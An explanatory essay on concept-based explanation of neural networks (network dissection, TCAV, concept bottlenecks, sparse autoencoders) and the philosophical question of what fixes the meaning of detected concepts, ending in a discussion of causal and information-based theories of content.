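# What makes learned concepts meaningful in concept-based explanation

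## Concept-based explanation and the question of what its concepts mean

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what a neural network does in words that people already use. A network that classifies photographs passes a grid of pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, which feeds into the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every possible label. These numbers don't come with names, so a concept-based explanation ties some of them to a concept. A concept is a property, kind or relation that a person can name, such as "striped", "beak" or "bone spur", and that serves as a unit of explanation.

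Much of the interest in concepts came from dissatisfaction with saliency maps, an older kind of explanation that highlights the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to the level of abstraction, because a map shows which parts of one picture mattered, while people tend to reason with groups of similar cases. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had already tested how well the maps inform people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in the image, then tested each network on pictures without the word to see whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how much each of the two mattered. The maps conveyed the right answer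 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The standard example of the alternative comes from the same work. A classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and the explanation is "because it is striped". This is true of the classifier only if some state inside the network stands for stripes and helped produce the label. Stripes in the photograph aren't enough, because a network could also get to "zebra" from dry grass and the outline of a horse. Readers will also take "striped" in their own sense, whatever the state inside the network responds to. How confident we can be on these points depends a good deal on where the word came from, and the main methods get their words in quite different ways.

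Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they extract an explanation from a model trained without regard to concepts. The alternative is to build concepts into the model. The best-known versions of both approaches date from 2017 to 2024, and the older ones are now of historical interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers fitted to activations are still used for auditing, that models with built-in concepts can now get those concepts from large pretrained models, and that sparse autoencoders extract concepts nobody specified in advance.

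### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Researchers had noticed that single neurons in image networks sometimes behave like detectors for recognisable things. One neuron in a network that classified places, for example, responded to table lamps. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to measure this behaviour. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, and normalised the labels so that each corresponds to an English word. The labels cover objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, and most mark exact regions of an image.

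The networks in question are convolutional: a unit computes an activation at every position in the image, which gives a coarse map. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues find the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They scale the map up to the size of the image $x$ and keep the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. Then they compare it with $L_c(x)$, the region that carries the label $c$:

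$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This "intersection over union" is 1 if the two regions coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several labels exceed that threshold, the highest-scoring one becomes the unit's name. The paper's example involves 1,197 such comparisons for a single unit. The name therefore comes from a dataset that people had already labeled with no particular network in mind, and the procedure attaches it to the unit after training.

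To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed online raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described them. For units that raters had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions written by people. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a successor, CLIP-Dissect, that needs no labelled regions. It compares 20,000 common English words with the unit's most activating images and picks the best match according to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space so that their similarity can be computed.

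### Directions from a user's examples

A concept need not be represented by a single neuron. Kim and colleagues looked for it in a whole layer, where the activations for an input $x$ form a vector $f_l(x)$ with one entry per neuron of layer $l$. The user chooses a word and collects pictures that illustrate it, say striped textures, along with a set of random pictures. In one test, thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The method runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. A simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict whether a concept is present is called a probe. The vector $v_C^l$ that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

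So far this only yields a direction. To connect it with the label, let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from the activations in layer $l$ to the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

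If the value is positive, a small push of the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of all inputs $X_k$ with the label $k$ for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big]$$

Here $|X_k|$ is the number of those inputs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9, regardless of how large the derivatives are.

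Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, the test ruled out a high score for "dotted" in one layer, and "striped" consistently ranked first among the CAVs that passed. In the experiment with printed captions, TCAV scores also closely matched what each network had relied on. With this method, the user names the concept after the network has been trained, and only the chosen pictures connect that name to the network. Those pictures may fit more than one concept.

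### Building the concepts in

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) moved the naming of concepts to before training. People choose a list of concepts and annotate every training example with them, and the network has to predict the label from its scores for those concepts. The model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps an input to $k$ scores, one for each named concept, and $f$, the inference layer, maps those scores to a label. Similar models for faces and animals date from 2009. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to convert an ordinary network, by resizing one layer to $k$ neurons and penalising the $j$-th neuron for departing from the $j$-th annotation.

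They tried it on 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis, using x-rays and ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs, that radiologists had assessed. Their other dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Because the bird annotations were noisy, they gave every bird of a species the same labels, based on the majority. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they labelled all crows that way.

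There are several ways to train such a model. One can fit $g$ and $f$ separately, each on the human annotations, or fit $g$ first and then train $f$ on its output. Joint training does both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the label $y$ and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how firmly the annotations hold each score to its name. Near zero they hardly do, and the result is an ordinary network. At moderate values the scores can partly adapt to the task, which leaves room for leakage, that is, information in a score beyond the concept in its name. On the birds, a jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of test photographs against 17.5% for the ordinary network, and on the x-rays it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary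 one. It got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. Probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong.

The design is attractive because $f$ receives only the scores. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one score and read off the new grade. Koh and colleagues point out that such an edit changes the model's estimate of the spur and is not evidence of what would happen if the knee itself changed.

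Current bottleneck models often do without human annotators. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a label-free design in which a language model writes the list of concepts, CLIP similarities between image and word replace the human annotations, and a sparse linear layer makes the prediction. This design still names the concepts before applying them to images.

### Sparse autoencoders

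Network dissection, TCAV and the original bottleneck models can only find concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Sparse autoencoders instead find candidate concepts in the activations, which are then named afterwards. Researchers turned to them because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, the AI company Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A common hypothesis, known as superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, almost at right angles to the others.

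A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give it this form. For an activation vector $x$, the strength of direction $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the reconstruction is

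$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_{i}\|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active direction, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. No term measures whether a direction is meaningful. The hope is that a direction that improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty will correspond to something a person can recognise.

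Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used the method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

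The directions have no names, so a person or a program has to propose one for each by reading the inputs that activate it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a language model to do this. The model reads passages where a direction is active, writes a description, and then uses only the description to predict the activations on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. These descriptions are hypotheses, and some are poor. Among the first five directions in one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

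Directions in vision models are now named in several ways. A vision-language model can describe the images that most activate a direction. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead feeds a blank white image to the vision encoder, switches the direction on, and has a language model describe what the encoder then represents. The paper presents this as a causal alternative to relying on correlations. *CFM* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to image patches encoded by CLIP and finds words for the directions using CLIP's own text encoder.

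### Vehicle and content

All of these methods end with a concept detector, which is a part of the model, or a function fitted to it, whose score indicates how far a concept applies to an input. It is easy to confuse the detector with what it detects, especially when one word is used for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that represents something (such as a neuron's activation, a direction in a layer or a bottleneck score), from the content, which is what that state represents.

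Some findings are only about vehicles, the internal states that carry a concept. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer and counted how many distinct concepts still matched a single unit. The number fell by 80%. Yet the rotated layer holds exactly the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same outputs. So two networks can agree on every input and still differ in whether their individual neurons match human words. The result is evidence about where a network stores "striped", but it gives very little evidence about whether "striped" is the right word for what is stored there.

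That further question concerns content, and naming a vehicle does not settle it, because the same vehicle can be given different names. In Bau and colleagues' comparison, a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically labeled "crosswalk". Cunningham and colleagues found a direction in a language model that fires mostly on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Other directions cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", and removing the first direction mainly lowered the score the model gave to "s" as the next token. Perhaps "apostrophe with an s to follow" describes the direction better than "apostrophe", and the two names imply different contents for the same vehicle. Williams and colleagues ask more generally what grounds a state's content, that is, what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The grounds might be the inputs that activate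 the state, the outputs it leads to, the examples it was trained on, or its relations to other states.

### Three questions about one word

With the distinction in hand, "because it is striped" turns out to raise three questions:

- Does the detector have a definite content?
- Does the user share that content, that is, mean the same thing by the word?
- Does the prediction depend on it?

Each can fail while the others hold. If a neuron responds to stripes, radiator grilles and piano keys in no discernible pattern, there may be no fact that it stands for stripes, however strongly it drives the zebra score. Or a direction may definitely stand for alternating light and dark bands of any kind, including ploughed fields, while the user takes "striped" to describe an animal's coat. The user will then expect the wrong behaviour from the network, even though nothing is wrong inside it. Or the network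 may detect stripes in the user's sense but base its label on the grass, in which case the explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the prediction depends on.

The questions are often conflated, partly because a definition of "concept" can already answer some of them. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes one definition of concepts as human-interpretable features of the input "that are important for the model's decision-making process". Under that definition, the model depends on every concept. The paper's own default definition, a notion that one can describe in natural language, leaves open whether the model depends on it.

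The evidence for content, dependence and sharing also differs. Templeton and colleagues make two claims about a direction such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge: that the concept is reliably present in the text when the direction is active, which concerns content, and that changing its activation changes the model's behaviour in a fitting way, which concerns dependence. Koh and colleagues use accuracy on held-out annotations to estimate alignment, meaning a match between the model's concepts and the true ones. This accuracy is evidence about sharing to the extent that the user applies the word as the annotators did. A TCAV score is evidence about dependence. It shows that the zebra score rises along a certain vector, but the reason to call that vector "striped" is the pictures used to produce it. Dependence comes in degrees, since a concept can be related to a prediction, as Yeh and colleagues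 stress, without being sufficient to account for it.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is diagnostic of a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Her correction would adjust what she intends only if the concept vector stands for aneurysms, they are what she calls aneurysms, and the network's grade depends on them.

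## Why example sets do not fix what a concept means

In the retina study, only a set of example pictures tied the doctor's word "aneurysm" to a vector in the network. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that such a tie is too loose. Tim Räz is a philosopher of science, and his argument about post-hoc methods has four steps:

1. The methods pick out a concept by its instances, that is, by pictures or parts of pictures to which it applies.
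2. These instances make up only part of the concept's extension, the set of all things to which it applies.
3. A partial extension is compatible with more than one meaning.
4. So the methods leave open which meaning the detected concept has.

The first step describes how the methods work, and the second is hard to deny for a word like "striped", which applies to far more things than anyone will ever photograph. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third step. Räz objects only that people who look at the instances can't tell which concept a network has. He doesn't deny that networks have concepts. He uses a deliberately undemanding account, on which having a concept is an ability and requires no consciousness or mental states. On this account, a network has a concept's extension if its activations sort the instances from everything else. It has at least part of the meaning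 if it also represents some of the concept's links to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

### Extension and intension

The distinction behind the third step goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can learn something from hearing that they are the same, so the phrases must differ in some other way. Frege called what a phrase refers to its reference, and this other aspect its sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later settled on the terms "extension" and "intension". A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the meaning that determines which things those are.

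In *Intensional entities*, Bealer (1998) gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Every well-formed creature that has one organ has the other, so the two terms have the same extension, but they express different concepts. On the standard view, intension determines extension, and the example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. So even a complete list of instances would not fix what a concept means, and a TCAV user may have only thirty instances.

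How much this matters depends on where the rival meanings part ways. Carnap treated an intension as a function that gives a word's extension in every possible state of affairs, which is a convenient way to compare cases. "Striped" and "high-contrast" already disagree about plenty of real pictures, and a set of examples fails to separate them only if it happens to leave those pictures out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" agree about everything alive, but an illustrator could draw an exception. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" agree in every possible case, so no example, real or invented, will ever separate them. (Carnap's function can't separate them either, and Bealer counts this against theories that reduce meanings to such functions.)

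### Quine's rabbit and van Fraassen's bad lot

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker agrees whenever there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, these answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, since nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one. They also fit "time-slice of a rabbit". Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which of these the speaker refers to. Räz needs only the weaker claim that the instances don't reveal the answer, which may be true even if there is one.

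Räz's own example is an image region that contains an airplane. In an earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), he notes that "a tube with wings" also describes the region. In the published version, he suggests that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He calls this a version of Quine's problem, but it is milder because a photograph could help to tell the two descriptions apart. A chrome towel rail, for example, is a shiny tube with horizontal bars but not an airplane. The true counterpart of Quine's rabbit would be "undetached airplane part", which covers the same pixels as "airplane" in every photograph. Users have little reason to worry about that description, because a network that responded to it would behave in exactly the same way.

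Räz's other source is Bas van Fraassen's objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. The best hypothesis anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, identify the missing premise that none of the explanations people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have. They ask for a reason to believe that the truth is among the hypotheses people have considered, but they don't claim that it probably isn't.

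The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction discusses several repairs that philosophers have proposed. Adding "none of these" to the list makes it complete, but this hypothesis predicts nothing in particular. Another repair is to accept the winner only if it is also good enough in absolute terms, though nobody has a settled criterion for that. It is safer to conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than the other candidates. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would permit the inference only to people who already have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, and people tend to reach that point late in an inquiry.

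### The argument applied to three methods

Network dissection faces the bad lot problem because it takes its labels from a fixed list and can't choose a concept that isn't on it. Its 0.04 overlap threshold does require a label to be "good enough", but the threshold is low. The comparative conclusion that "airplane" fits this neuron better than the other labels do is easier to defend. Longer lists, such as the one in CLIP-Dissect, help. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use coherent concepts for which people have no words, and no list would then contain the right label. Räz considers dropping the list and letting people name the highlighted regions freely, but they would then have to choose between "airplane" and "shiny tube" by eye.

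Feature visualization, which Chris Olah and colleagues presented in 2017, uses a manufactured picture instead of collected ones. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image $x$ to find

$$\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some such constraint, the result can be a degenerate pattern. The user no longer has to work out what a set of pictures has in common, but still has to decide what the one picture shows. Some of these images seem to mix several meanings, and others have none that anyone can discern. Räz adds that the penalty may introduce artefacts, and that the optimiser may stop at an image that is only better than its near neighbours, so that the bad lot now consists of images. The method also shows only where activation peaks. Bold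 black-and-white bars might be the peak both for a neuron that responds to stripes and for one that responds to contrast.

TCAV gives users the most control because they can choose any number and variety of examples. Räz grants that this partly overcomes the indeterminacy.

### Four rules for one set of pictures

Suppose a user wants a concept vector for "striped". Every positive picture she collects is both striped and high-contrast, such as a zebra or a pedestrian crossing. Every negative picture is neither, such as fog or a plain grey wall. Four rules then sort her pictures perfectly. They are the columns of this table:

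| Picture | striped | high-contrast | both | either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (striped, high-contrast) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fog (neither) | no | no | no | no |
| Grey pinstripe on grey cloth (striped only) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Black cat in snow (high-contrast only) | no | yes | no | yes |

She could add a thousand zebras and a thousand foggy mornings without eliminating any of the rules. To narrow them down to one, she needs both the pinstripe and the cat, because either one alone leaves two rules. The number of rules that fit grows quickly as attributes are added. With $k$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^k$ combinations, and if the examples cover only two of them, $2^{2^k-2}$ rules fit, which is 4 for two attributes, 64 for three, and 16,384 for four.

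TCAV fits a linear classifier, which can't express most of those rules, but this doesn't rescue the user. Imagine a layer with only two neurons. One has activation $s = 1$ for striped pictures and 0 otherwise, and the other has activation $h = 1$ for high-contrast pictures and 0 otherwise. Her positives all lie at $(1,1)$ and her negatives at $(0,0)$. The linear classifier that keeps the greatest distance from both groups has its boundary at $s + h = 1$. That line runs exactly through the pinstripe at $(1,0)$ and the cat at $(0,1)$, so the classifier is undecided about precisely the pictures that matter. The concept vector is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the zebra score rises by $a$ per unit of $s$ and by $b$ per unit of $h$, its sensitivity to "striped" is

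$$S = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A network that ignores stripes and relies on contrast has $a = 0$ and $b > 0$. The sensitivity is positive for every photograph, so "striped" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. Retraining with new foggy negatives gives the same result every time, so the concept also passes the significance test.

In practice, TCAV's negatives are random pictures, and some will be high-contrast without stripes. Those pictures count against "high-contrast" and "either". "Striped" and "both" remain possible meanings until the positives include faint stripes. If 5% of the striped pictures a search engine returns are faint, a random sample of thirty will contain none with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. If the search engine never returns faint stripes, a larger sample won't help.

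### What happens when the pictures change

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of images affects explanations of real networks. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with the same methods, once using 19,733 labelled images from ADE20k and once using 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, the dataset used in network dissection.

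Network dissection gave 123 neurons a label from both collections. The two labels were very different for about half of these neurons (60 by the main text's count, 69 by the appendix's). One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several things, seems to explain few of these differences, since only 7 of the 69 neurons exceeded the 0.04 threshold for both of their labels. A missing label doesn't always explain the difference either, because a collection's images can lead dissection to choose a worse label even when a better one is available. Neuron 257 was labelled "tent" with ADE20k, at 0.042, just above the threshold, and "bus" with Pascal, at 0.279, although ADE20k has the label "autobus" and dissection gave it to other neurons.

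For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors learned from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that were common enough in the combined data. Each vector did reasonably well on its own dataset. Given one random image with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked the two correctly 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors 88%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because the activations of different neurons are often correlated, so two quite different directions can rank the same images similarly.

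A simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in an image, gave equally unstable results. With ADE20k it explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks, and with Pascal by playthings and roads. Some of this is unsurprising because the datasets contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. In such pictures "bed" and "sleeper" appear together, as stripes and contrast do in the invented example. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This should make explanations more reliable for similar images, but it also carries over the correlations in the training data, so rival interpretations of a concept that differ only on unusual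 pictures would still fit the examples.

The study also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" makes most sense if the network can recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for the concepts to the activations of a standard image network. They measured performance by normalised average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures with the concept at the top and is corrected for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts, against 37.5% for the scene classes. For the attributes in the bird dataset it was 2.3%, against 65.9% for the species. For each of ten scene classes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom" all five were harder, although "toilet"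 came close, at 39.9% against 43.3%.

This affects what a concept vector means as well as how accurate it is. Most pictures of toilets are also pictures of bathrooms, so if a network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, its "toilet" vector may be responding to the room. However, the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network had trained on them throughout, while the concepts were learned only through a linear fit, in some cases from little more than ten positive examples.

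A separate experiment with 125 online participants suggests that long lists of concepts also overtax readers. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. They mostly preferred explanations with no more than 32.

Language models show the same dependence on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that most activated each one. In a collection of questions from the web, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they described characters pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. The neurons they studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns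 across four datasets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem partly to looking only at the inputs with the highest activations. The top ten sentences would exclude any song question that left neuron 221 inactive, even though such a question would be evidence against the "songs" reading.

### How much the replies remove

Räz thinks the problem is partly curable. He suggests, among other things, applying several methods that go wrong in different ways and trusting a label more if they agree, an approach known in population biology as robustness analysis. Feature visualization depends on an optimiser and TCAV doesn't, so an artefact of the optimiser is unlikely to mislead both. But agreement doesn't rule out errors that the methods share. For example, a visualization full of bold bars, a neuron that overlaps with regions labelled as stripes and a vector made from zebra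 pictures could all suggest the label "striped" in a network that detects contrast.

Synthetic data can rule out more candidate rules, because whoever generates the pictures can add the missing pinstripe and the missing cat, and can even draw a creature with a heart and no kidney. With $k$ attributes, one picture for each of the $2^k$ combinations separates all the rules that depend on those attributes alone. Ten attributes require 1,024 kinds of picture, which is feasible. But nobody can list every attribute that might matter, so the bad lot problem recurs for the list of attributes, as it did for the list of labels. Räz expects the main difficulty to be finding a principled way to label the intermediate concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that when several explanations fit all the evidence, only additional assumptions can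 decide between them, and work on identifiability studies which assumptions are enough.

Räz also looks to the links between concepts. In his account these links belong to the intension, so they could provide evidence that instances can't. He cites a network whose task was to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and in which Bau and colleagues found an airplane detector. A state that supports both of these classes has some of the connections that "airplane" has for people. A shiny-tube detector might support them too, but it should also support "bathroom", because bathrooms have towel rails. If the state doesn't support "bathroom", that is evidence that it represents airplanes rather than shiny tubes.

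Such evidence could rule out many interpretations, but to find the links, researchers must identify the concepts they connect, using methods that Räz considers unreliable. Quine also objected to this kind of test. Suppose the translator points to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts. But the words she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" is consistent with rabbit parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether one can always reinterpret the language in this way. A classifier leaves somewhat less room for reinterpretation than an unknown language does, because people named its outputs before training, but the network also learned those names from labelled instances.

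### The same problem for people

Children also learn words from examples, and they manage it. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, model an ideal learner who hears a word on many occasions. Each time, several candidate meanings occur to the learner, always including the right one, and the learner keeps only those that have occurred every time. A simple bound shows how this can work even with infinitely many wrong candidates. If candidate $i$ occurs to the learner with probability $q_i$, independently on each occasion, it survives $t$ occasions with probability $q_i^t$. So

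$$P(\text{some wrong meaning survives}) \le \sum_i q_i^{\,t}$$

If infinitely many candidates are equally plausible, this sum is infinite however long the learner waits. But if, for example, plausibility falls off slowly as $q_i = i^{-0.1}$ for $i = 2, 3, 4, \ldots$, the sum is below 0.04 after fifty occasions. Blythe and colleagues conclude that a very weak ranking of the candidates is enough to learn a word.

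The exception is a wrong meaning that comes up every time. Its $q_i$ is 1, so more examples never rule it out, and Blythe and colleagues believe this case was Quine's real concern. People settle such cases by assumption. Quine's translator, for example, assumes that the speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits".

That assumption is much harder to justify for networks. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) applies Quine's argument to a vision system whose label "wolf" referred to snow. Psychologists have proposed that children assume a new word names a whole object, which would rule out snow, but nothing guarantees that a network has the same preference. Fluent use of a word doesn't settle what it means either. *Concept Alignment* (2024) draws on Quine to argue that taking part in a conversation doesn't by itself give anyone access to the concepts the other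 party intends.

If Quine is right that reference is indeterminate even in a person's own language, then nobody can demand more determinacy from a network than human speakers have. His critics find such indeterminacy unacceptable because people seem to know what they mean. Quine still thought that translation works well in practice, since there are good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit". Researchers can take a similar attitude to networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a position on which researchers use the directions from a sparse autoencoder to predict and control a model, without claiming that these are its real concepts. On that view, a user has to rule out only the rival interpretations that would lead to different behaviour on the inputs the network will receive.

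Whether a set of examples is enough depends on what the user does with the word. Suppose a retina network responds to small dark red dots, and in one clinic's photographs these are always aneurysms. A doctor who labels the concept "aneurysm" from example pictures will make correct predictions about that clinic. If she also expects the network to work with a new camera, on which specks of dust look like small dark red dots, she is relying on the intension of "aneurysm", and her examples give her no grounds for that. What the network was trained to do, or how its later layers use the state, might give her grounds, if a theory of content can show that these facts bear on what the state represents.

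## What gives a network's internal state a content

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for human thoughts, but many appeal only to physical facts, such as what causes a state, so researchers can apply them to networks too. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the leading theories of this kind and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. Their argument doesn't settle what any particular state represents, and the theories can disagree about this.

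A unit that fires for both cats and cars is a good case for comparing theories of content. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a polysemantic unit for which feature visualization, run three times with slightly different settings, produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Leaving the bees aside, the unit might mean "cat or car"; it might mean "cat", in which case firing for a car is an error; or it might have neither meaning.

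### Causes, and the need for error

Causal theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them (*Causal theories of mental content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a version based on information. He held that a state carries the information that a dog is present if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that a dog is present is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise that probability.

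Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define two measures that help to compare candidate contents. Let $s$ be a feature of the world and $r$ the response of a neuron or unit. The entropy $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the feature, in bits, and the mutual information $I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s|r)$ is the amount by which knowing the response reduces that uncertainty. Then

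$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

Sensitivity is 1 if the response reveals the feature completely, and specificity is 1 if the feature accounts for all the variation in the response.

Suppose a quarter of the photographs in a collection show cats, a quarter show cars and half show other things, and the unit fires for every cat and car but nothing else. The uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a cat is 0.81 bits. Knowing the unit's response reduces it to 0.50 bits, because a firing unit leaves even odds between a cat and a car. The mutual information is 0.31 bits, which gives a sensitivity of 0.38 and a specificity of 0.31 for "cat", while both are 1 for "cat or car".

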